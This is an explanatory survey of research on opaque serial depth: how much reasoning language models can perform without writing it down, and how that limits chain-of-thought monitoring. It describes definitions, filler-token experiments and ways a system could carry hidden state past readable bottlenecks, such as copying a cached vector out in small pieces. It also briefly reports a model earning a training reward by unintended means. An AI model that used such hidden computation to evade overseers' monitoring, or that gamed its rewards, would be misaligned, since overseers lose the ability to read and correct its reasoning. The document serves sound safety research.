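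The text determines the probabilities for the next token but not which token the software will draw, so Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the input. A rebuilt cache can also differ slightly from the original, because a computer may round numbers differently when it processes tokens in parallel.

A guessing game shows what it means for the text to be the whole state. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. A standard transformer could settle on a number in its cache before the first guess, but the prompt and the weights would determine it, so the same prompt would always lead to the same number. To pick one at random, the model has to sample it as a token. Mozer and colleagues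 also tested a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in text first, which wrote down 42 as its number and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Writing the number down had made it available to every layer, but the model still failed to use it.

The text can be the complete state without being a complete explanation. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, has their memory wiped every ten seconds, and can add only one word between wipes. They would write whatever helped them continue. They might do several calculations in their head and record only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understood.

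Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program works out each number from all the earlier ones, so the list so far is all it needs to continue. Yet the list doesn't show how the program gets from 14 to 42. The program could also compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Or it could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, so the list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work equally well, but a reader who assumed these were the actual Catalan numbers would be wrong about all of them.

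### How many steps the rebuilding takes

Text also determines the state of many models that reason in vectors. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the hidden state that returns to layer 1 is computed from earlier tokens, so anyone with the weights and the text can work out every hidden state and cache entry. The same is true of a model that takes several hidden steps before each token, as long as it adds no unrecorded randomness. We therefore can't distinguish these models from standard transformers by asking whether the cache contains anything beyond the text.

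Standard and full-bandwidth transformers differ in how much of the cache rebuild must happen in sequence. A standard transformer with L layers can rebuild its cache in one parallel pass, L layers deep, regardless of text length. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the top-layer state at one generated token is needed to start processing the next. An exact rebuild therefore takes T sequential passes for T generated tokens, or about T × L layers in sequence.

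If L layers are enough to rebuild the whole cache from the text, then no stored result needed a hidden chain of computation longer than L layers. If an exact rebuild takes T × L layers, the model had room for a much longer chain that did not have to pass through any sampled token.

A model with room for such a chain may not use it. Wang and colleagues tried to approximate the cache of a full-bandwidth transformer with a few parallel passes instead of the long sequence of steps. They tested this on four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens. After three passes, the rebuilt keys and values differed from the originals by about 1.2%, and the model's most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Most of the remaining difference came from rounding, since a single parallel pass that used the true hidden states was still off by nearly 1%.

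If the model had relied heavily on hidden chains running through hundreds of tokens, three passes should not have come so close, so it probably made little use of them on these problems. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the model had only about a billion parameters. Its training also never used more than three passes at a time, which gave it little opportunity to learn longer chains.

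### The layer order as a defect

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, who work at Google DeepMind, regard the layer order as a structural weakness of transformers. Their concern is state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date picture of a changing situation. They write it as

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

where s(t) is the picture after input t, x(t) is the new input, and f is the rule for updating. If each update really needs the previous picture, the access rule pushes it into a higher layer than the last one. Sooner or later the picture reaches the top of the stack and there is nowhere left to put the next update.

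A model can fail well before it runs out of layers. In one of Mozer and colleagues' examples, a man named Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. It had switched to the financial meaning of "bank" without acknowledging the change.

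A 2025 study of Gemma2-9B by Lepori and colleagues offers an explanation. In the early layers, the representation of "bank" mixed the two meanings, and it came to represent the river meaning only in deeper layers. If this happens at layer 6, layers 1 to 5 have no access to the resolved meaning at any later word, and they may already have linked "bank" with "ATM". Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

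Writing "river bank" in a chain of thought would avoid the problem, but Mozer and colleagues consider this a poor solution for everyday inferences. People settle on the meaning of a word without talking themselves through it, and a model that has to spell out every such decision uses computation and fills its context. Mozer and colleagues prefer architectures that can pass results from deep layers back to shallow ones without turning them into text.

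They also explain why standard transformers do as well as they do. A model can often look up an old fact in the text, so it doesn't need to keep a running record. It can track two objects separately, so it can update them in parallel. And for some tasks, including parity, the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with input length. The proofs of such results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

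According to Mozer and colleagues, running the same layers several times doesn't remove the limit either. It makes the stack taller, but each update still has to happen higher in the stack than the last. Some looped designs avoid this by letting early iterations read cache entries that later iterations wrote.

Mozer and colleagues think that to track a changing state indefinitely, a model needs a dependence between positions that rules out processing the whole text in parallel during training. The order of the layers makes parallel training possible, so removing the limit on hidden chains means losing some of that parallelism. They suggest reducing the loss by training a standard transformer first and adding the recurrent connections only at a later stage.

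## Measuring the computation between tokens: opaque serial depth

Counting layers shows how long a chain of computation can run between tokens, but a layer is an imprecise unit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a simple linear one. They use a stricter unit, circuit depth, from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work different problems require.

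### Circuit depth

A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, connected by wires. A gate can compute its output only when all its inputs are ready. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates.

Suppose a circuit has to add eight numbers. If it adds them one after another, it needs seven additions in a row, so its depth is 7. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the four results in pairs, then adds the last two, it still performs seven additions, but its depth is only 3. Adding n numbers in pairs this way takes a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, which is log₂ n rounded up.

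The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. This measures how much of the work has to happen in sequence, even with an unlimited number of processors. The definition needs a limit on circuit size, because otherwise a shallow circuit could compute any function by looking up the answer in a giant table of every possible input.

### What theory says about writing steps down

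A transformer has the same number of layers however long its prompt is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that, as a result, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs, and some can compute a majority vote.

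Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that many simple-looking problems lie outside TC⁰. One is simulating any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from state to state as it reads each symbol. For example, working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps amounts to simulating such a machine. The obvious method is to carry out the swaps one at a time.

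Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain of thought can overcome this limit, depending on how its length grows with the length of the input:

- With a logarithmic number of tokens (around ten for an input of 1,000 symbols), the model gains little. Under standard conjectures, it still can't decide in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- With a linear number (around a thousand), it can simulate any finite automaton. In the cups example, it can write down the arrangement after each swap, so that each step needs only the previous arrangement and the next swap.
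- With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The route problem needs only a quadratic number, or around a million.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer without a chain of thought is confined to AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰, if each number inside the model has a fixed number of bits. With T steps of chain of thought, transformers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. Those gates may all lie on one path, so the depth available to the model can grow with the length of the text it writes. In experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks such as combining permutations and repeated squaring, especially in models with few layers.

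These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't give the length at which a particular model with 24 or 60 layers must start to fail. The claims about what transformers cannot do without a chain also depend on unproved conjectures. The claims about what they can do, like the parity result, show only that suitable weights exist. To construct them, Merrill and Sabharwal assume idealised attention and slightly unusual normalisation. They also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be impractical.

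A more recent result applies to any transformer, regardless of its training, and doesn't require its chain of thought to be readable. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. The paper proves that a model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling when its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler. Producing the replacement and then the answer takes only a constant number of forward passes, each of fixed depth, so the total depth is also fixed.

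Even here, the accuracy ceiling on a serial task has to fall below 100% only when inputs are long enough, and how long can depend on the model. He and colleagues tested this with small transformers, most with four layers, on problems much like the cups. Models that wrote out each intermediate result solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 items, but their accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without a chain did well only up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers.

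The same paper reports that open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems when their chains of thought were erased. The losses show that models trained to reason in writing rely heavily on it, but a single pass might still be able to do better, since nobody knows the highest accuracy it could reach on those problems.

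### The Google DeepMind definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn these ideas into a number for a specific model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation the model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate step. They define it in stages:

1. Draw the whole run as one circuit. If a model generates 500 tokens, the circuit contains 500 copies of the forward pass, with each copy's output token wired to the inputs of all the later copies.
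2. Mark the points that a person can read. The prompt and the final output always count. In a standard transformer, so does every token of the chain of thought.
3. From each marked point, trace the computation backwards, stopping wherever it reaches another marked point.
4. Find the depth of the computation in between, which is the longest path in the shallowest circuit that could perform it. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters.
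5. Take the largest of these depths.

In a standard transformer, every token cuts the circuit, so the result is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context.

A gate in this definition can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds, and applies the function again, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, bringing the total to 9.

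Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one circuit that performs the network's computation and measure its depth. This gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. They did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and also released a program that does it automatically. The table lists the manual and automatic bounds at each model's maximum context length.

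| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's results are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts, such as folding the addition of a constant into a sum the circuit already computes. But it takes seconds instead of hours and needs only the architecture, not a trained model.

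Context length has little effect on opaque serial depth. The formula for Gemma 3 1B is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds only 8.

The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with about as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones. But most of the difference comes from the model having 28 layers instead of Gemma's 48, and they compared only one mixture-of-experts model.

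### The Redwood Research definition

The second step of the DeepMind definition does not specify which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether someone who sees only those points can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering what training optimised those points to be.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second suggestion into a set of rules. Their organisation, Redwood Research, works on AI safety and published an earlier version in September 2026. They call a point in the computation "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

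- **Starting point.** Pre-training has taught the model to produce material there that people can understand. This includes code, images and audio, as well as text written by other models.
- **No new outputs.** Virtually every possible output got its meaning from pre-training. Markers with a clear assigned meaning, such as the end of a text, are also acceptable.
- **No change of use.** The developer has not modified the model to treat these outputs as a different type of data.
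- **No gradients through the point.** Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which trace an error back through the computation. They must not pass from later parts of the computation back through this point. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this one, but consider it important enough to state separately.

The third condition excludes text that only carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Suppose a developer trained one network to translate a model's final hidden state into a long passage of text, and another to translate the passage back before the next step. Text would appear between the steps, but the system would work as if it passed the hidden state directly.

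The resulting measure, NLS depth, is the length of the longest path that avoids all natural-language-rooted points. The gates are also more powerful than DeepMind's, since each can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. Sheffield and colleagues limit a circuit to 10²⁶ gates. They prefer a fixed number because a polynomial limit has a definite meaning only for a family of networks of increasing size.

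A developer can work out NLS depth before training a model, because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer intends to run the model. Tests of how readable a chain of thought is require a finished model. Ordinary reinforcement learning, prompting and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) don't change the depth. Training updates don't count towards it either, even though gradients carry information from the last layer to the first, because the updates are not part of the system that answers a question. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies use opaque serial depth as a baseline in published policies on their architectures.

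### Working through the formula

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream, and S is the context length. The logarithms are there because most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. In a more general version, the depth of one layer is

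3⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 8

where h is the size of an attention head and m is the width of the feed-forward part. If h is 128, its term is 7. If m is four times d, its term is ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2. The constants then add up to 7 + 2 + 8 = 17, which gives the shorter formula.

Take a model with 60 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are exactly 12 and 17, so the depth is

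60 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 82 = 4,920

Doubling the context length would add 60 to the depth, and doubling the width of the residual stream would add 240. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth to 9,840. If the model took a thousand reasoning steps by feeding its hidden state back to the first layer, with no readable bottleneck on that path, the depth would be about 4.9 million.

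For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives a depth of 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues also counted the depth in detail and got 1,954. In their count, the 22 layers that attend to only the latest 512 tokens have a depth of 73 each, and the four that attend to the full context have a depth of 79 each. Producing the output token adds 32.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of 4,490 for the same model, more than twice Redwood's. The figures differ because the teams used different gates and optimised their circuits to different degrees. A Redwood gate can take in two 16-bit numbers on each wire and do several operations at once, and Redwood's circuit also runs some normalisation steps in parallel with other work. Figures from the two papers therefore can't be compared.

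Sheffield and colleagues suggest that when an architecture is secret, its developer should report its depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculating both in the same way. Without such a rule, it is hard to interpret claims like that of OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

By the Redwood measure, no open model that reasons in a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has grown roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many is about twice as deep.

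They use this relationship to estimate how fast depth would grow if developers kept scaling up standard transformers. A well-known scaling rule is to increase parameters in proportion to the square root of training compute, which would make depth grow as the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, like the one from a thousand latent steps, would take about 34 years.

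This is an extrapolation from open models, and developers could add layers faster. But it fits how they have recently made models reason for longer, mostly by having them write more text.

### What the measure misses

NLS depth does not measure whether a person can still understand the text, so it would stay the same if reinforcement learning gradually turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a measure that a developer can calculate before training. They considered requiring the text to remain legible, but worried that this would encourage developers to train models directly to produce clean-looking English, which could make the text a less accurate record of the reasoning.

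Even legible text need not reveal the algorithm behind it, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

The measure can also give a high score to harmless computation. In each of its 61 layers, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, so together the runs add 12,200, which is most of the model's score. But the procedure has only 16 numbers as input and no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning of its own. Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition.

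They discuss using 256-bit gates as a possible repair. The 16 numbers take up 512 bits, so they would fit into the two inputs of one gate, and the whole procedure would add very little depth. But a gate that large could also replace an entire learned component with few inputs and outputs, unless the definition stopped treating the model's weights as constants built into the gates. A procedure that rescaled a larger table would cause the same problem again.

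Another open model, Kimi-K3, is a less clear case. It has a high depth for its number of layers because some of them use a recurrent form of attention. Sheffield and colleagues think the high depth makes the model somewhat more worrying, though probably less so than if it came from stacking ordinary layers.

Both cases arise because the measure counts sequential steps and ignores how much computation each step does. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a better version might give more weight to paths that involve more computation. NLS depth would also fail to reflect the danger if models that already reason at length in vectors started exchanging vectors with one another instead of text. For such groups of models, Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total computation that does not pass through natural-language-rooted text.

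The choice of readable points can matter more than any of this. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the depth of a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds. If what passes between rounds counts as unreadable, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If it counts as readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. (The standard model's own figure is 21,235, but this doesn't contradict the finding that no open model exceeds 17,000, because the calculation predates the Redwood definition.)

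The two teams disagree about a technique called token superposition, in which a model takes a blend of several possible tokens as its next input instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count each blend as readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends in pre-training. If the 60-layer model above reasoned this way for a thousand steps, the Redwood formula would give a depth of 4,920 with the blends counted as readable and 4.9 million otherwise.

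Depth is also only an upper limit, and a model may not have learned to use all of it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend also testing models' abilities without a chain of thought, but they don't want to base the definition on such tests, because the results depend on how hard researchers push a model to answer without writing out its reasoning, and the tests can be run only after training.

### Counting bits instead

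Sheffield and colleagues also consider defining a bottleneck as any point where the model outputs only a small number of bits at a time. This definition would avoid most judgements about language and training. An ordinary token would count because it carries at most about 17 bits, but a hidden state of thousands of numbers would not.

This rule would be easier to state formally, but it would also allow tokens that people can't read. Some researchers have trained models to reason in invented tokens with no assigned meaning in any human language. Such a model would have the same depth under the bit-counting rule as one that reasons in English. Sheffield and colleagues think the rule might still be useful, because feeding back whole vectors may start to give models a real advantage at a smaller scale of training than invented tokens would.

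Caching causes a further difficulty because it lets a system pass a complete hidden state from one long computation to the next through outputs that are each small enough to count as a bottleneck. Suppose a model computes a 65,536-bit vector and caches it. Over the next 3,856 forward passes, it does almost no new computation and copies the vector out 17 bits at a time. The next substantial pass can then read the whole vector.

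The rule can't treat every use of a cache as hidden reasoning, since standard transformers use one too. Sheffield and colleagues suggest limiting the total number of bits that pass through the bottlenecks to a fixed fraction of the total computation. In the example, the thousands of extra passes would add many bits but almost no computation, so the system could exceed the limit. Another option is to cap the computation used for any one token at a fixed multiple of the average.

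Either limit could also exclude legitimate systems. For example, a model that controls a robot in real time might need to produce a lot of output with little computation, or to use far more computation for some decisions than for others. Sheffield and colleagues expect that people may still have to judge such applications case by case, rather than relying only on bit counts.

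## What models can do without writing it down

To find out how much of the available depth a model has learned to use, researchers make it answer without a chain of thought (often shortened to CoT) and see which problems it still gets right. A correct answer can come from four sources:

- Serial steps: the model computes a result in one layer, uses it in a higher layer to compute the next, and so on.
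- Parallel work: the model computes many things at once and then combines them. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, for example, but none of them depends on another.
- Recall: the model learned the answer in training, as it might with a famous puzzle.
- Statistical shortcuts: asked which language the author of *Don Quixote* wrote in, a model can answer "Spanish" because of the title, without identifying Cervantes.

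Only serial steps test the depth limit. The other three can raise a model's score even if it uses very few of its layers in sequence.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues express models' abilities in terms of human working time. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

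For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its success rate p on questions that take a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b log t − a))

The fit gives a and b. The model's 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, that is, when log t = a/b. For GPT-5.5, this horizon was about three minutes.

The human times assume that the person has a calculator, pencil and paper. Some came from existing data and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times for the remaining benchmarks. The researchers also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts with reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens.

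That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 performs 1,500 serial steps in one pass, because even a model with 100 layers couldn't fit 1,500 steps that each depended on the last. Either much of o3-mini's text was not strictly necessary, or GPT-5.5 reached the answers by a shorter route. Human time can also overstate how many serial steps a model needs. A person takes about 20 times as long to look up 20 separate facts as to look up one, while a transformer can retrieve many facts in the same few layers. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks include factual recall, though they think the overall figure tracks reasoning well, if imperfectly.

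The time horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Kwa and colleagues had earlier reported a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks for models that could reason in text. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separate after GPT-4 because most progress since then has come from written reasoning. The tasks in the two studies differ, so the exact ratio between the doubling times means little, but the explanation fits the way developers have trained recent models.

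Extending the trend gives a time horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has already passed the 2028 figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used.

Some of the 43 benchmarks require a longer answer or several turns, which makes them a weaker test of the depth limit, because every token of a long answer starts another pass through the layers. Including them left the growth rate roughly unchanged. Ward and colleagues regard their horizons as lower bounds, since answering immediately is unnatural for models trained to reason first, and better prompts might improve their performance.

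### Filler tokens

A different kind of experiment puts filler tokens (a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100) between the question and the answer. Each filler token gives the model another position at which to compute, but a reader learns nothing about the problem from it.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' chains of thought with filler dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues got small models to use filler, but only after training them on specially prepared examples. Then in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did better with filler even though nobody had trained them to use it.

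*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt began with ten solved examples, and the filler was the same for every question. The table gives accuracy without filler and with a count from 1 to 100 as filler, for the ten models that the researchers could force to answer directly.

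| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
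| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |

Writing filler improved the three Claude and Gemini models' scores on nested arithmetic, but it did not clearly improve any open-weight model's. More models improved on multiplication. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable because the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs when told to write filler. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which had almost no room to improve because it scored 99.8% on nested arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without filler.

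For Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6. This is expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the problem, since positions before the question can't attend to it.

Some gains have a different explanation. In one test on Qwen3-235B without solved examples, filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have been working on the question at those positions, so the researchers suggest that filler may have helped by shifting attention or the position of the answer. Filler can also lower accuracy through effects unrelated to reasoning. A list of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy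 from 90.6% to almost zero, partly because the model wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

The same study tested whether filler helps a model follow a second instruction that its visible output never explains. The system prompt told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 44.5% of those cases with filler and 33.5% without, and its multiplication was no worse with filler. Filler didn't significantly help with two harder rules. The odd-product rule takes little extra computation, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit. The result shows that filler can help with a side task, but not that the model did another long calculation without writing it down.

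Baherwani and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect by training Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and letting the model choose among types of filler. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. But filler gave the trained model no lasting advantage over answering without it. Training improved the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right, but hardly improved single attempts. Fine-tuning on examples didn't transfer the ability either.

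In another experiment, the model received two questions at once, and the rewards encouraged it to work on the second while writing about the first. It earned the reward in other ways. For example, when training penalized the share of text about the second question, the model wrote more about the first. These failures come from one model and a few methods, so other training might succeed.

### More width, but no more depth

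Filler tokens are fixed in advance, so under the access rule they can't lengthen a chain of computation, but they allow more parallel work. In a 60-layer model, 100 filler tokens add 6,000 layer applications, while the longest chain is still 60 layers.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that the extra width lets transformers compute more functions. If each number in the model has a fixed number of bits, a transformer without filler tokens can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, the smaller of the two classes of constant-depth circuits described earlier. With a polynomial number of filler tokens, transformers can compute all of them. The filler positions act as the gates of a circuit, and two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. In the paper's experiments, two-layer models learned parity with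 filler tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

They also proved that filler does not replace depth. For any fixed number of layers, some deeper transformer can solve problems that the shallower one cannot solve with any polynomial amount of filler. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) likewise describes filler as controlling the width of the computation and repeated layers as controlling its depth.

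*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines how two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use the extra filler positions. One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Applying the model's output matrix to the residual stream at each layer and position, a technique called the logit lens, shows which number scores highest there. The first number appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

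To check that the model relied on these values, Brauer and colleagues copied cache entries for the filler positions from one question to another that differed only in the first fact. On average, the answer to the source question moved up 70 places in the model's ranking of possible answers. Copying only the entries for the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved it up 65 places.

Their most revealing task was a small system of equations, in which each value depends on the one before:

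x → c₁x → y → c₂y → answer

Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The internal readings suggest that this wasn't a gain in serial reasoning. Without filler, the values appeared one after another at higher and higher layers, all at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, the values were spread across the dots but kept the same order by layer. When the model wrote out its working, each value instead appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. This matches what the access rule requires, but the comparison averages over 500 examples of a single task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that filler and written working use different algorithms.

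Whenever fixed filler corrects a standard transformer's wrong answer, the problem must already have fitted within the model's layers. The model lacked room to do the work, or didn't do it reliably enough. A score measured without filler can therefore understate what the model's depth allows.

The hidden values were also fairly easy to recover. Brauer and colleagues gave a second language model the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions, but not the question. Its top two guesses included the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers chose tasks whose intermediate values have simple names, and the models were not trained to conceal anything.

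### Questions with several hops

In early 2026 Greenblatt measured how well models answer two-hop and three-hop questions, which require recalling two or three real-world facts in sequence. As Brauer and colleagues recount, he found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. If Gemini 3 Pro is a standard transformer, this improvement can't have come from extra depth.

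Such scores are hard to interpret for real-world facts, because the training data may have stated the combined fact directly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. GPT-2-sized models trained from scratch on these people's biographies reached up to 97% accuracy on single-fact questions, but only about 1% on questions that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

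Karmim and colleagues then added combined facts to the training data for some of the people, in nine different formats. The best format raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for these people, including on questions that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. For everyone else it stayed at 1–2% in every format, and three-hop accuracy was no better even for the people with combined facts. They conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. A good two-hop score can therefore arise without a reusable second step. Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, so the result doesn't show what a frontier model can do.

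*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models generalised reliably when the second hop stayed within what they had practised in training, and failed when it did not, even if they knew both facts. A plausible reason is that the model may have learned to retrieve the second fact only in earlier layers than the one where it finds the first. The paper suggests running the same layers again so that both lookups can use them.

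### Counting the serial steps

Two or three hops use only a small part of the available depth. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) designed a task that needs a chosen number of steps and has no known shortcut. The model receives a list of links that form a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre, and the name of a target node at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node on that branch. If the branch runs from the centre through D and E to the target F, the answer is D. All branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the links between the target and the centre.

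Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it credit only for the final answer. They then tested whether it beat chance for at least one number of branches. This test is lenient, since a model could pass while making many mistakes.

Without writing out the path, a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which outsiders cannot fine-tune, managed five steps with no examples in the prompt and seven with examples. When models were allowed to write out the path, they solved branches of 20 steps, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates.

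The architecture doesn't explain these limits. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. In an earlier study by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long searches handled at least 15 steps in one pass. In principle, a model could also join links in pairs, as with parity, and cover eight steps in three rounds.

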